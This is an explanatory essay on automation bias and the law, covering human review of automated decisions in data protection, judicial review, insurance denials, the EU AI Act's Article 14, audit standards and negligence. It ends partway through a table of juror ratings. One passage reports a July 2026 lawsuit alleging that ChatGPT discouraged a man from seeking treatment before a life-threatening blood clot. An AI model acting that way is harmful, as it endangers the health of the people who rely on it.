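If the official follows the score automatically, they may have fettered their discretion, which means treating a choice as already made when the law required them to make it. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), which is unrelated to the targeting system of the same name. The housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture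 minister decide. An official who stops benefits whenever a score is high similarly lets a computer's output determine the decision.

The official may also have ignored a relevant consideration, such as a doctor's letter that the score did not reflect, though Kazim and Tomlinson warn that this ground is fairly narrow. Or the official may have used a score for something its designers did not intend. A score that predicts which claims are worth investigating is a poor reason to stop a claim, and relying on it could mean taking account of an irrelevant consideration or making an error of fact.

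Public bodies also have a duty of inquiry, which under a 1977 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside means taking reasonable steps to find out the facts they need. This ground of challenge is the closest to weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence. But judges usually let the public body decide how much investigation is enough, and step in only if its choice was unreasonable. A decision might well survive a challenge on this ground even if the official skipped one letter in a long file.

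A claimant does not always have to prove automation bias to win. If the official's reasons ignore the doctor's letter and the letter mattered, the court can quash the decision without deciding whether the official ignored it because of the computer or for some other reason. The case is harder when the complaint is the deference itself. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system that sorts cases by risk, where every case it marks as high-risk ends in a refusal. To prove over-reliance, the claimant would need detailed data on past decisions, which the public body may not have collected or may not want to release. Even complete data might not settle the matter, because all the high-risk cases could have deserved refusal.

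### Judges and officials who say they decided

Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. However, courts in several countries have had to consider how much weight to give the fact that a person made the decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had referred in court to Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the program worked because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court said judges could consider such scores but could not let them determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings about their limits.

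The Supreme Court relied partly on the sentencing judge's later explanation that the score had only confirmed what other factors showed, and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may be true, since the judge had also mentioned the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. But it is hard for a judge to know what they would have done without a score they had already seen. Like the readers of AI summaries described earlier, the judge could be honest and still underestimate the score's influence.

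The Federal Court of Canada gave even less weight to how the decision was made in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian man who wanted to start a business in Canada. The applicant objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, software that organises applicants' information for officers. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that the officer had made the decision. The court had to assess whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

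A reasonableness review can catch an officer who ignored an important document, which is Kazim and Tomlinson's simpler type of case, without requiring the court to inquire into what the officer was thinking. It works less well if the reasons are thin, or if software helped to write them. A language model can produce a paragraph that mentions every document in the file, so a court that looks only at the reasons may find nothing wrong with a decision that no officer really considered.

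In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt. He lost in an Australian court because two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no such decision. They reasoned that a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and the officer who generated the letter had not gone through one about the interest. Requiring a real human decision can protect people from computer errors, but it can also let a public body avoid commitments made in its own computer-generated letters.

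The Court of Appeal in England was more sceptical of human checking in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about facial recognition cameras. The police pointed out that an officer always looked at a possible match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a complete answer, noting that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. They found that the force had not done enough to discover whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling was about public bodies' duty to consider equality, so it does not settle when an official has fettered their discretion.

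### Doctors who sign insurance denials

American health insurers often promise customers that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. A doctor who signs a denial without reading the patient's file may therefore break a contract or a statute, even if data protection law does not cover it.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch at once. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system dealt with inexpensive, routine procedures, that patients had already received the care and that the report misrepresented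 the process.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the patients' claims in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* and allowed others to continue. Part of the argument was over whether a process like this one satisfied the terms of health plans that gave the decision on medical necessity to a medical director.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the families of patients who needed nursing care after leaving hospital allege that the insurer cut off payment based on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care. They also allege that it pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says it uses the program to help plan care, not to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to go ahead, because the insurer had said in its own documents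 that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. He dismissed the other claims because he considered that federal Medicare law displaced them.

Those rulings settled which claims could proceed, and neither established that the doctors had failed to decide. The families in *Lokken* also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. If both figures are right, they show that many of the appealed denials were wrong, but not that 90% of all denials were. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the denials that patients did not appeal could have been wrong much less often.

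California has since written the requirement into law. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law does not set a minimum time for the review, but a doctor who denies claims in batches without opening the files would have difficulty showing that they considered this information.

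### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

The three areas of law look for similar signs that a person really took part, though they give them different weight.

| Sign | Data protection | Judicial review | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | UK draft sets no minimum, but a glance is not enough | Matters mainly as evidence that the official did not consider the case | Central to the complaint against Cigna |
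| Authority to disagree | Essential | Essential, since an official who always follows a score may have fettered their discretion | California gives the decision to a qualified clinician |
| Access to the file | Reviewer should consider the data behind the output | Official must make reasonable inquiries | California requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history |
| Rate of disagreement | UK regulator warned about routine agreement in 2019 | Can help to prove over-reliance, if the claimant can get the data | Families in *Lokken* allege pressure to stay close to the prediction |

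A very accurate system shows the weakness of these signs. Suppose a program answers yes or no in 10,000 cases and is right in 99% of them, so it makes 100 mistakes. A reviewer who agrees with it 99% of the time overrides it 100 times.

That could describe an excellent reviewer who corrects all 100 wrong answers and changes no right ones. It could also describe someone who reads nothing and changes one answer in every hundred at random to look independent. On average, only one of those 100 changes would correct a mistake, and the other 99 would make correct answers wrong. With the 99 mistakes left uncorrected, the total would be 198 errors, almost twice as many as the program would have made alone.

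In general, if the reviewer catches *c* of the 100 mistakes, 100 − *c* remain and the reviewer adds another 100 − *c*, for a total of 200 − 2*c*. The reviewer does better than the program only if *c* is more than 50, which means more than half of the overrides are correct. An agreement rate of 99% is compatible with any value of *c* from 0 to 100. An employer that set its staff a target for disagreeing would make things worse, since the easiest way to meet it is to change answers without reading anything.

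An investigator can learn something from a reviewer's complete agreement with a program only after many cases. A program that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases, so a reviewer who never disagreed with it might have been reading every file. Over 500 cases that chance falls to about 0.7%, and a reviewer with no overrides has almost certainly missed a mistake. The calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently and that the investigator knows the program's accuracy, which is often in dispute outside an experiment.

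Review time is more useful, but it can only rule out a real review. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but five minutes is enough either to read a short file carefully or to skim it for reasons to agree. A real review also requires authority and access, but both reviewers in the example could have them. The two differ in which answers they changed and whether they could explain why. An organisation could test reviewers by planting some cases with known errors, as researchers do in experiments, and counting how many each reviewer catches, though it would have to stop those cases before they affected anyone. None of the legal tests described here requires such a check.

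Under the SCHUFA judgment on EU law, the score could count as the decision even if the careful reviewer had read every file, because a company that follows a score in 99% of cases arguably "draws strongly" on it. Under the UK draft, the same reviewer would probably have provided meaningful human involvement in all 10,000 cases, while the careless one would have provided it in none, not even the 9,900 that the program got right.

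In judicial review in England and Wales, the program's accuracy might protect a careless reviewer. A court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. A public body could argue that this is almost always so when the program is right 99% of the time. But people whom the program got wrong have far more reason to sue, so claimants are not a random sample of the 10,000. The court would need to look at the evidence that the official should have reviewed in the claimant's own file.

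## Rules that require awareness of automation bias

The legal tests for whether a human made a decision mostly don't depend on psychology. An official can show automation bias and still have made the decision, and a claimant can often win without proving any bias. A few rules explicitly mention automation bias. The EU's AI Act places a duty on the companies that make AI systems, and the international standards for accountants place one on the professionals who use them.

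### What Article 14 requires

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the courts. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

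The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 lists what those people must be able to do, such as interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under point (b), they must also be able to "remain aware" that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the provision calls "automation bias".

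The duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must supply the system to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that makes this awareness possible for the people the deployer has chosen to oversee the system. In a hospital, these might be the doctors who read the output. If they are instead a small safety team in an office, point (b) does nothing directly for a doctor on the ward.

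The provider only has to "enable" awareness, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty this way. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking its effect on users. The word "remain" also supports their interpretation. A doctor who read the manual in January may have forgotten the warning by June, after several hundred correct outputs. Keeping that doctor aware presumably takes something that recurs during use, such as a display of the system's confidence or an occasional test case.

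A person can rely "automatically" on a system without making a mistake. A radiologist who approves 300 correct readings without looking at the scans has done so. The Act therefore covers the habit of not checking as well as the errors it leads to, much as Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition did. Omission errors fit the wording less well, because the Act refers to output that a system has produced, and a missing alert may not count as output.

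Point (b) applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations to a person who then decides. For most of these systems, the Act requires awareness and the power to override, but doesn't prescribe a particular check. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because two people looking at the same output together can be as prone to automation bias as one.

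The drafters did not explain why they named this bias and no other. Laux and Ruschemeier traced the wording to the Commission's first draft, in April 2021. A European Parliament opinion warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, and mentioned supporting experiments, but the final Act contains no such explanation.

### When the duty starts, and for whom

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the systems listed in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it less than a week before that date. It will now apply to stand-alone systems on that list from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The same dates apply to deployers' duties under Article 26. The regulation gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons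 for the postponement.

If a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only once its maker significantly changes the design. If one copy was sold before that date, every later copy of the same model is also exempt. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic program in 2031 that first went on sale in early 2028, and the maker would not have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

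Makers of medical devices and some other products may also get a partial exemption. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit certain requirements, including Article 14.

A weaker duty already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers must support the "AI literacy" of their staff, but under the 2026 amendments they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could probably comply by offering a general course.

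The Act would probably not help the patient in the allergy case, even after 2028 and even if the hospital were in the EU. The prescribing software compares a prescription with a field by following a rule that people wrote, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows such rules. Laux and Ruschemeier think that even SCHUFA's credit scoring is unlikely to meet the definition. Many of the ordinary systems that professionals over-rely on will therefore fall outside the only EU law that mentions automation bias.

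### Standards still in draft

Providers will look mainly to technical standards to learn what point (b) means in practice. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, including human oversight, in which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write standards.

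The human oversight standard was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore be less useful to a hospital that buys a system and has to decide who will oversee it and when.

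The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the draft a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human to the process. The amended Act also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, but sets no date for them.

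### A duty on the maker, causes at the workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for giving the job to a company that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Research links the bias to the user's tiredness, training and workload, the difficulty of the task, whether the user has to answer for the result, and how the system displays information. A software company controls the display and the instructions, but not, for example, how many patients a doctor sees in a night.

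The hospital can decide that, and Article 26 imposes duties on it. It must give oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training, and authority", and support them. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier would read it together with Article 14, so that a deployer must address any causes of the bias it controls. They fairly call this reading plausible, though a hospital could reply that the legislature named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

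Two provisions narrow the mismatch somewhat. Article 14 lets a provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If a provider's instructions limited a radiologist to a certain number of scans an hour, they would affect the hospital's rota. But providers have little reason to tell customers that they need more staff, and Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

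Providers may also know too little about their own products to give useful warnings. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. They found that a developer who builds on another company's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies. The employer that buys the software then has even less information.

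### Awareness and its effects

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that giving a doctor fewer patients may reduce automation bias without making the doctor more aware of it, so this measure falls outside the literal wording of point (b). A lecture on automation bias clearly fits the wording, though it may change nothing. They point to American proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in court, which include slower decisions, simpler tasks and records that can reveal a pattern, as well as reminders that people are fallible.

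If automation bias is mainly a matter of attention, there is another reason to doubt that awareness will help much. Knowing that people tend to over-rely on computers doesn't tell a doctor which of today's forty outputs is wrong. A doctor who takes the warning seriously would have to check all forty, which may be impossible, or check a few and risk missing the error.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the cautious wording may reflect how little psychologists know about what causes the bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to reduce it. A legal duty to reduce it would be hard to meet without that knowledge.

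### Proving a breach

A company that breaches Article 14 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority would need evidence about what users knew or how they behaved to fine a company for breaching Article 14(4)(b). Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, once proved, could be evidence that a provider failed in its duty. But a single decision rarely proves bias, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been.

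Re-running the oversight process as an experiment after every complaint, to test for automation bias, would cost too much. Psychologists might develop a standard test for the bias, but they still dispute how well a comparable test for unconscious prejudice predicts what people do. The remaining option is expert witnesses, who could examine the information that staff received and the time stamps on their decisions. Experts could spot a reviewer who took two seconds, but would have more trouble identifying one who took five minutes and still deferred to the system.

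Ordinary compliance checks have the same difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional methods such as checklists cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could really overrule the system, and that this ability declines when the system is good. He proposes that companies promise in their contracts to pay clients if human oversight fails, though courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay much more than the client's actual loss.

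The problem of proof is probably worse for an injured patient than for a regulator. The patient has one decision to complain about, but Article 14 governs how a product is designed, so a regulator could give the product to fifty users, plant some errors and see whether the maker's warnings help people catch them. The regulator would not have to explain what went through one doctor's mind. Laux and Ruschemeier consider such testing a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system.

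Their argument also points to a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only looks for deviations in decisions that people have already made and is not meant to influence those decisions without proper human review. The reviewer may still defer to such a system, but Article 14 will not apply because the system is no longer high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider automation bias before claiming this exemption. After the 2026 amendments, providers must still document their assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

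### A moving standard, and the risk of overcorrection

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the "state of research". Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on how people work with AI, including evidence about other biases. If testing every arrangement is too expensive, a standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. In July 2025 they chose standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

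A standard that changes with the research would stop a company from relying on a manual written in 2027 after later studies showed that such manuals do not work. It would also bring disagreements in the research into the law. A provider could find one study in which explanations help users and another in which they make wrong answers more convincing. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to look closely at the experts' credentials and to give more weight to research independent of the industry.

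Algorithm aversion is the main reason to include other biases. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who trusts it too much corrects 10 of the 50 errors and wrongly reverses 5 good outputs, which leaves 45 mistakes. After a strong warning, the same reviewer corrects 25 errors but reverses 30 good outputs, which leaves 55. A provider could present this as a success under point (b) because the reviewer now follows 25 wrong outputs instead of 40, even though more people get the wrong decision.

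These figures are invented, and a good warning could improve both numbers. But a provider that worries only about automation bias has no legal reason under point (b) to measure the second one. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that a provider could design its system around the mistakes its users are likely to make in both directions, to minimize the total harm from errors, though the Act does not require this. Doctors would also have to divide their attention between frequent warnings and all the other messages on their screens.

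Complying with Articles 14 and 26 would also not settle whether a decision is solely automated under data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision could still count as solely automated even if the person who made it was fully aware of automation bias.

### What accountants have to doubt

Accountants already have rules that name automation bias. The international ethics code for accountants has included it since the end of 2021, and the auditing standard ISA 220 (Revised), on managing audit quality, applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2022. Both describe it as a tendency to prefer what an automated system produces, despite conflicting evidence or a person's own reasoning giving cause to doubt it. This definition puts more emphasis than the AI Act does on the person who has a reason to doubt the computer and follows it anyway.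 Both also list other biases, such as anchoring and overconfidence.

Both texts describe automation bias in explanatory material, which helps accountants apply the requirements without adding new ones, and neither makes it an offence. Auditors must exercise professional scepticism, which the auditing standards define as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind" and a critical assessment of evidence. The ethics code requires all accountants to have an inquiring mind. Since December 2024 it has also required accountants who want to use the output of technology to determine whether the output is appropriate for the purpose. They should consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the tool for that use and whether they understand it well enough to explain it.

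ISA 220 also links scepticism to working conditions. It lists tight deadlines, tight budgets and over-reliance on automated tools among the things that can impede it. It suggests that the partner in charge of an audit warn the team about areas where bias is more likely, or bring in more experienced people. The person who plans the work therefore shares responsibility for the conditions in which others have to exercise judgment. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves those conditions largely to the deployer.

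The case of the trainee auditor who planned extra checks on weekend entries shows a weakness in this approach. She followed the software despite having a reason to question it, which fits the standard's description of automation bias. But a duty to be sceptical might not have helped her, because extra checks look like scepticism. Inspectors are also less likely to criticise an auditor for testing too many entries than too few.

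The Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI, and reported in June 2025 that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms did have processes for approving a tool before staff could use it, and they tracked how much staff used the tools.

The review did not measure automation bias, so it is not evidence that auditors defer too much to their tools. But a firm that counts only usage could not tell from a rising figure whether its auditors were using a tool well or accepting its output uncritically. It would also have trouble telling new employees how sceptical to be of a particular tool. In 2024, firms told staff at the American audit regulator that employees remain responsible for work they do with generative AI, and that supervisors should review it as they would any other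 work.

### Informing the user or requiring doubt

None of the experiments described earlier compared these two kinds of duty directly, but several tested something close to one or the other.

General education about AI seems to offer only weak protection against automation bias, since faulty advice still misled doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI. Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and the course may have helped somewhat. Specific warnings worked better, both with doctors and with people choosing job applicants.

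This supports a duty on the maker, provided the duty is to state where and how often its system fails. Point (a) of Article 14(4), which covers understanding a system's capacities and limitations, comes closer to that than point (b). Telling a doctor that a program misses one in five small wrist fractures is more useful than reminding them that people tend to trust computers.

Whether a duty to doubt works seems to depend on whether anyone checks. In the hiring experiment, a reminder of responsibility did not help, but holding students accountable for their accuracy did. Auditors are better placed than most professionals because they know that inspectors will read some of their files, though deadlines and budgets may matter more to them from day to day. Imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, so it is uncertain how much inspection adds for people who already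 take their work seriously.

The experiments therefore give most support to specific information about errors, and some to a duty to doubt when it is backed by a later review of accuracy. They give little support to a general reminder, whether from a software company or a professional body. Professionals can also doubt more sensibly when they have the maker's error figures, since one auditor or doctor sees too few cases to work them out alone. The law does not always combine a duty to doubt with access to those figures. Audit software is not on the Annex III list, so its makers will generally owe auditors nothing under Article 14 even after December 2027. An auditor who wants to know how often a program misses fraudulent entries will have to find out through the firm's contract with the maker or the firm's own tests.

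## Reasonable reliance and negligence

The AI Act and the accountants' standards govern what people do before anything goes wrong. Afterwards, an injured patient or client can sue for negligence. The court will then have to decide, mostly under rules that predate the software, whether the professional was careless to follow the computer or, in some cases, to override it.

### What the claimant has to prove

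In English law, as Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* summarises it, a person is liable if they owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. The claimant must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

A doctor owes a duty to a patient, so most disputes are about breach and causation. In the allergy case, breach is harder to prove because a court would have to decide whether a careful doctor on a busy night would have opened the letter. Causation is easier, because a doctor who had read it would almost certainly have chosen another antibiotic. With an unexplained risk score, causation can be harder to prove than breach. The patient may easily show that the doctor never questioned the score, but struggle to show that questioning it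 would have exposed the mistake.

A fault in the software does not excuse the doctor. Pye (2026), in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*, reports that British medical defence organisations, which support doctors facing claims, tell doctors to treat AI as "just another tool". But a doctor who used a faulty tool as carefully as a good colleague would have has not breached the standard of care, and is not liable just because the tool was faulty.

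An injured patient in England also has little prospect of a no-fault claim against the software's maker. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reports that, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, pure software will probably fall outside it. The Taskforce is an industry-led group whose legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026, does not bind the courts. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce concluded existing English law can resolve most disputes about AI.

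### Customary practice and reasonable care

The two main standards that courts apply to a profession are customary practice, which is what its members normally do, and reasonable care, which is what they should do. Under the reasonable-care standard, a court can find that a common practice is careless.

In most negligence cases, an American jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that professional malpractice is an exception, in which the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from custom. Choi justifies the exception on the grounds that professions such as medicine provide a vital service, depend on subjective judgment and carry a high risk of bad outcomes even when practiced well. Some American states have moved to asking what a "reasonable physician" would do.

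*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the English rule on medical negligence to *Bolam* (1957). A patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after the doctor gave no relaxant drugs. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

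Judges seldom reject expert opinion as logically indefensible, but they can. In *Marriott* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against a family doctor who had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The chance of a serious problem was small, but the possible harm was so grave that failing to refer him was not logically defensible.

The choice of standard could decide the allergy case. If most doctors on night duty rely on the allergy field, a standard based on custom protects a doctor who did the same, but a jury applying a reasonable care standard could find that the whole profession checks too little. An English judge would hear from experts about normal practice and then ask whether it makes sense, given that hospitals know the field is sometimes wrong.

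A standard based on custom can also penalise the first doctors to follow an AI system's unusual recommendation, because they depart from normal practice even if the evidence for the system is good. A few years later, when everyone follows the system, the same standard may protect doctors who no longer think about its output. In England, published guidelines reduce this problem somewhat, because following them is usually strong evidence of reasonable practice, though a doctor who departs from them needs to explain why.

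Under either standard, the court must judge the doctor by what the profession knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. The hospital was not liable because nobody then knew of the danger. A software error that no user had reason to suspect is similar until someone publishes a warning about it.

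### Whether accuracy creates a duty to follow

A doctor who disagrees with a system that is more accurate than the average doctor may seem careless. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law will come to require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better. They saw this as both an improvement and a danger, since the law might push doctors to rely too much on machines.

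Berz argues that better statistics are not enough, because a doctor has to act on what a person could reasonably understand about this patient, and a system with a good average success rate may still do badly for some group of patients. Under Berz's proposal, doctors would have a duty to use or follow an AI system only if an institution had endorsed it and they had enough information. Before adoption, they would need to know how the makers had tested it and where it fails. Each output would also have to come with something that helped the doctor interpret it.

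In *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), Berz makes a related argument that English courts should be as cautious about statistics here as they are when deciding what caused an illness. In those cases, courts that use population statistics also look for a plausible explanation.

The demand for information before adoption is convincing, but the demand for an explanation of each output may go too far. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and a doctor who withheld a well-tested drug for that reason would probably be negligent. The doctor needs evidence that the drug works in similar patients. If a hospital had equally good evidence about an AI system, it is not obvious why the doctor should also need an explanation of each result.

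The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies to clinical negligence. Whether doctors have a duty to use a system will therefore depend largely on how many responsible doctors use it, and on whether those who refuse can give a logical reason.

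### A check that barely reduces errors

Even when a professional can check an output, it may be unclear whether a careful one would. If an aid answers 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50, a professional who always follows it makes 50 errors. Suppose a second professional checks every answer and catches 20 of the aid's errors, but wrongly overrides 19 (2%) of the 950 correct answers. The second professional makes 49 errors, 30 from the aid and 19 new ones, which is only one fewer than the first.

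Checking stops helping when the wrong overrides equal the errors caught, which happens at 20 out of 950, or about 2.1%. At 3%, the checker would make about 58 errors and would do better to follow the aid every time.

American lawyers often analyse precautions with the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A precaution is due if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

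*B* < *P* × *L*

English judges weigh similar factors, including the seriousness of the risk and the burden of avoiding it, but they do not treat this as a calculation.

Suppose each check costs £6 of the professional's time and each error costs £20,000. Checking prevents one error in every 1,000 cases, which saves an average of £20 per case. Since £20 is more than £6, the formula requires the check, even though it only reduces the number of errors from 50 to 49.

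That answer would change if the rate of wrong overrides rose from 2% to about 2.07%, because the saving would fall to £6 and checking would no longer be worthwhile. Few hospitals could measure the rate that precisely. The answer also depends on every error costing the same. If a wrong override led only to an unnecessary scan costing £2,000, the 20 errors caught would save £400,000 and the 19 wrong overrides would cost £38,000. Checking would then save £362 per case, making it clearly worthwhile.

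A court hearing a claim against a professional who followed a system's error could easily overestimate the value of checking. The claimant's lawyer can point out that checks catch 20 errors per 1,000 cases, saving £400 per case for £6 of effort. But professionals who check also sometimes override the system when it is right, and including the harm from those overrides reduces the saving in the original example to only £20 per case. The patients harmed by the overrides would bring separate claims, accusing the professional of ignoring a good system.

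Causation is a further obstacle. If the professional skipped the check and one of the aid's 50 errors harmed a patient, there is only a 40% chance that the check would have caught it, because it catches 20 of the 50. On those figures alone, the patient would lose, even if skipping the check was careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of surviving for ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% after his doctor's mistake. A patient harmed by the aid's error could still win by proving that the error was easy to spot, as it would be if a letter described an allergy.

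According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the Taskforce's final statement also considers a looser test, under which it can be enough that the breach materially contributed to the damage. It is uncertain whether this test would help where someone skipped a check. The omission does not add to the injury by degrees, since the check would either have caught the mistake or not.

The careful professional in the example still follows 30 wrong outputs, so following a wrong output does not prove carelessness. The professional who never checks is right 95% of the time, but that average does not justify following an output that a patient's file plainly contradicted. A court needs to know what the professional could have seen in that patient's case and what checking would have required.

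### Few judgments so far

Courts have rarely had to apply these principles to AI. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes liability for AI as an area where "few cases have yet reached the courts", and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* makes the same point. In the United States, most malpractice cases settle privately, and those that go to trial can take years.

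Most of the recent American lawsuits over AI and health care do not address when a doctor may reasonably rely on AI. The claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth concern the insurers' promises about who would decide on coverage. CBS News reported that in July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. Winters had consulted the chatbot himself, so his case will not decide when a doctor may rely on one.

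### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Because so few judgments are available, researchers have asked members of the public to decide hypothetical cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

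*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with higher ratings meaning that participants found the doctor's conduct more reasonable.

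| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
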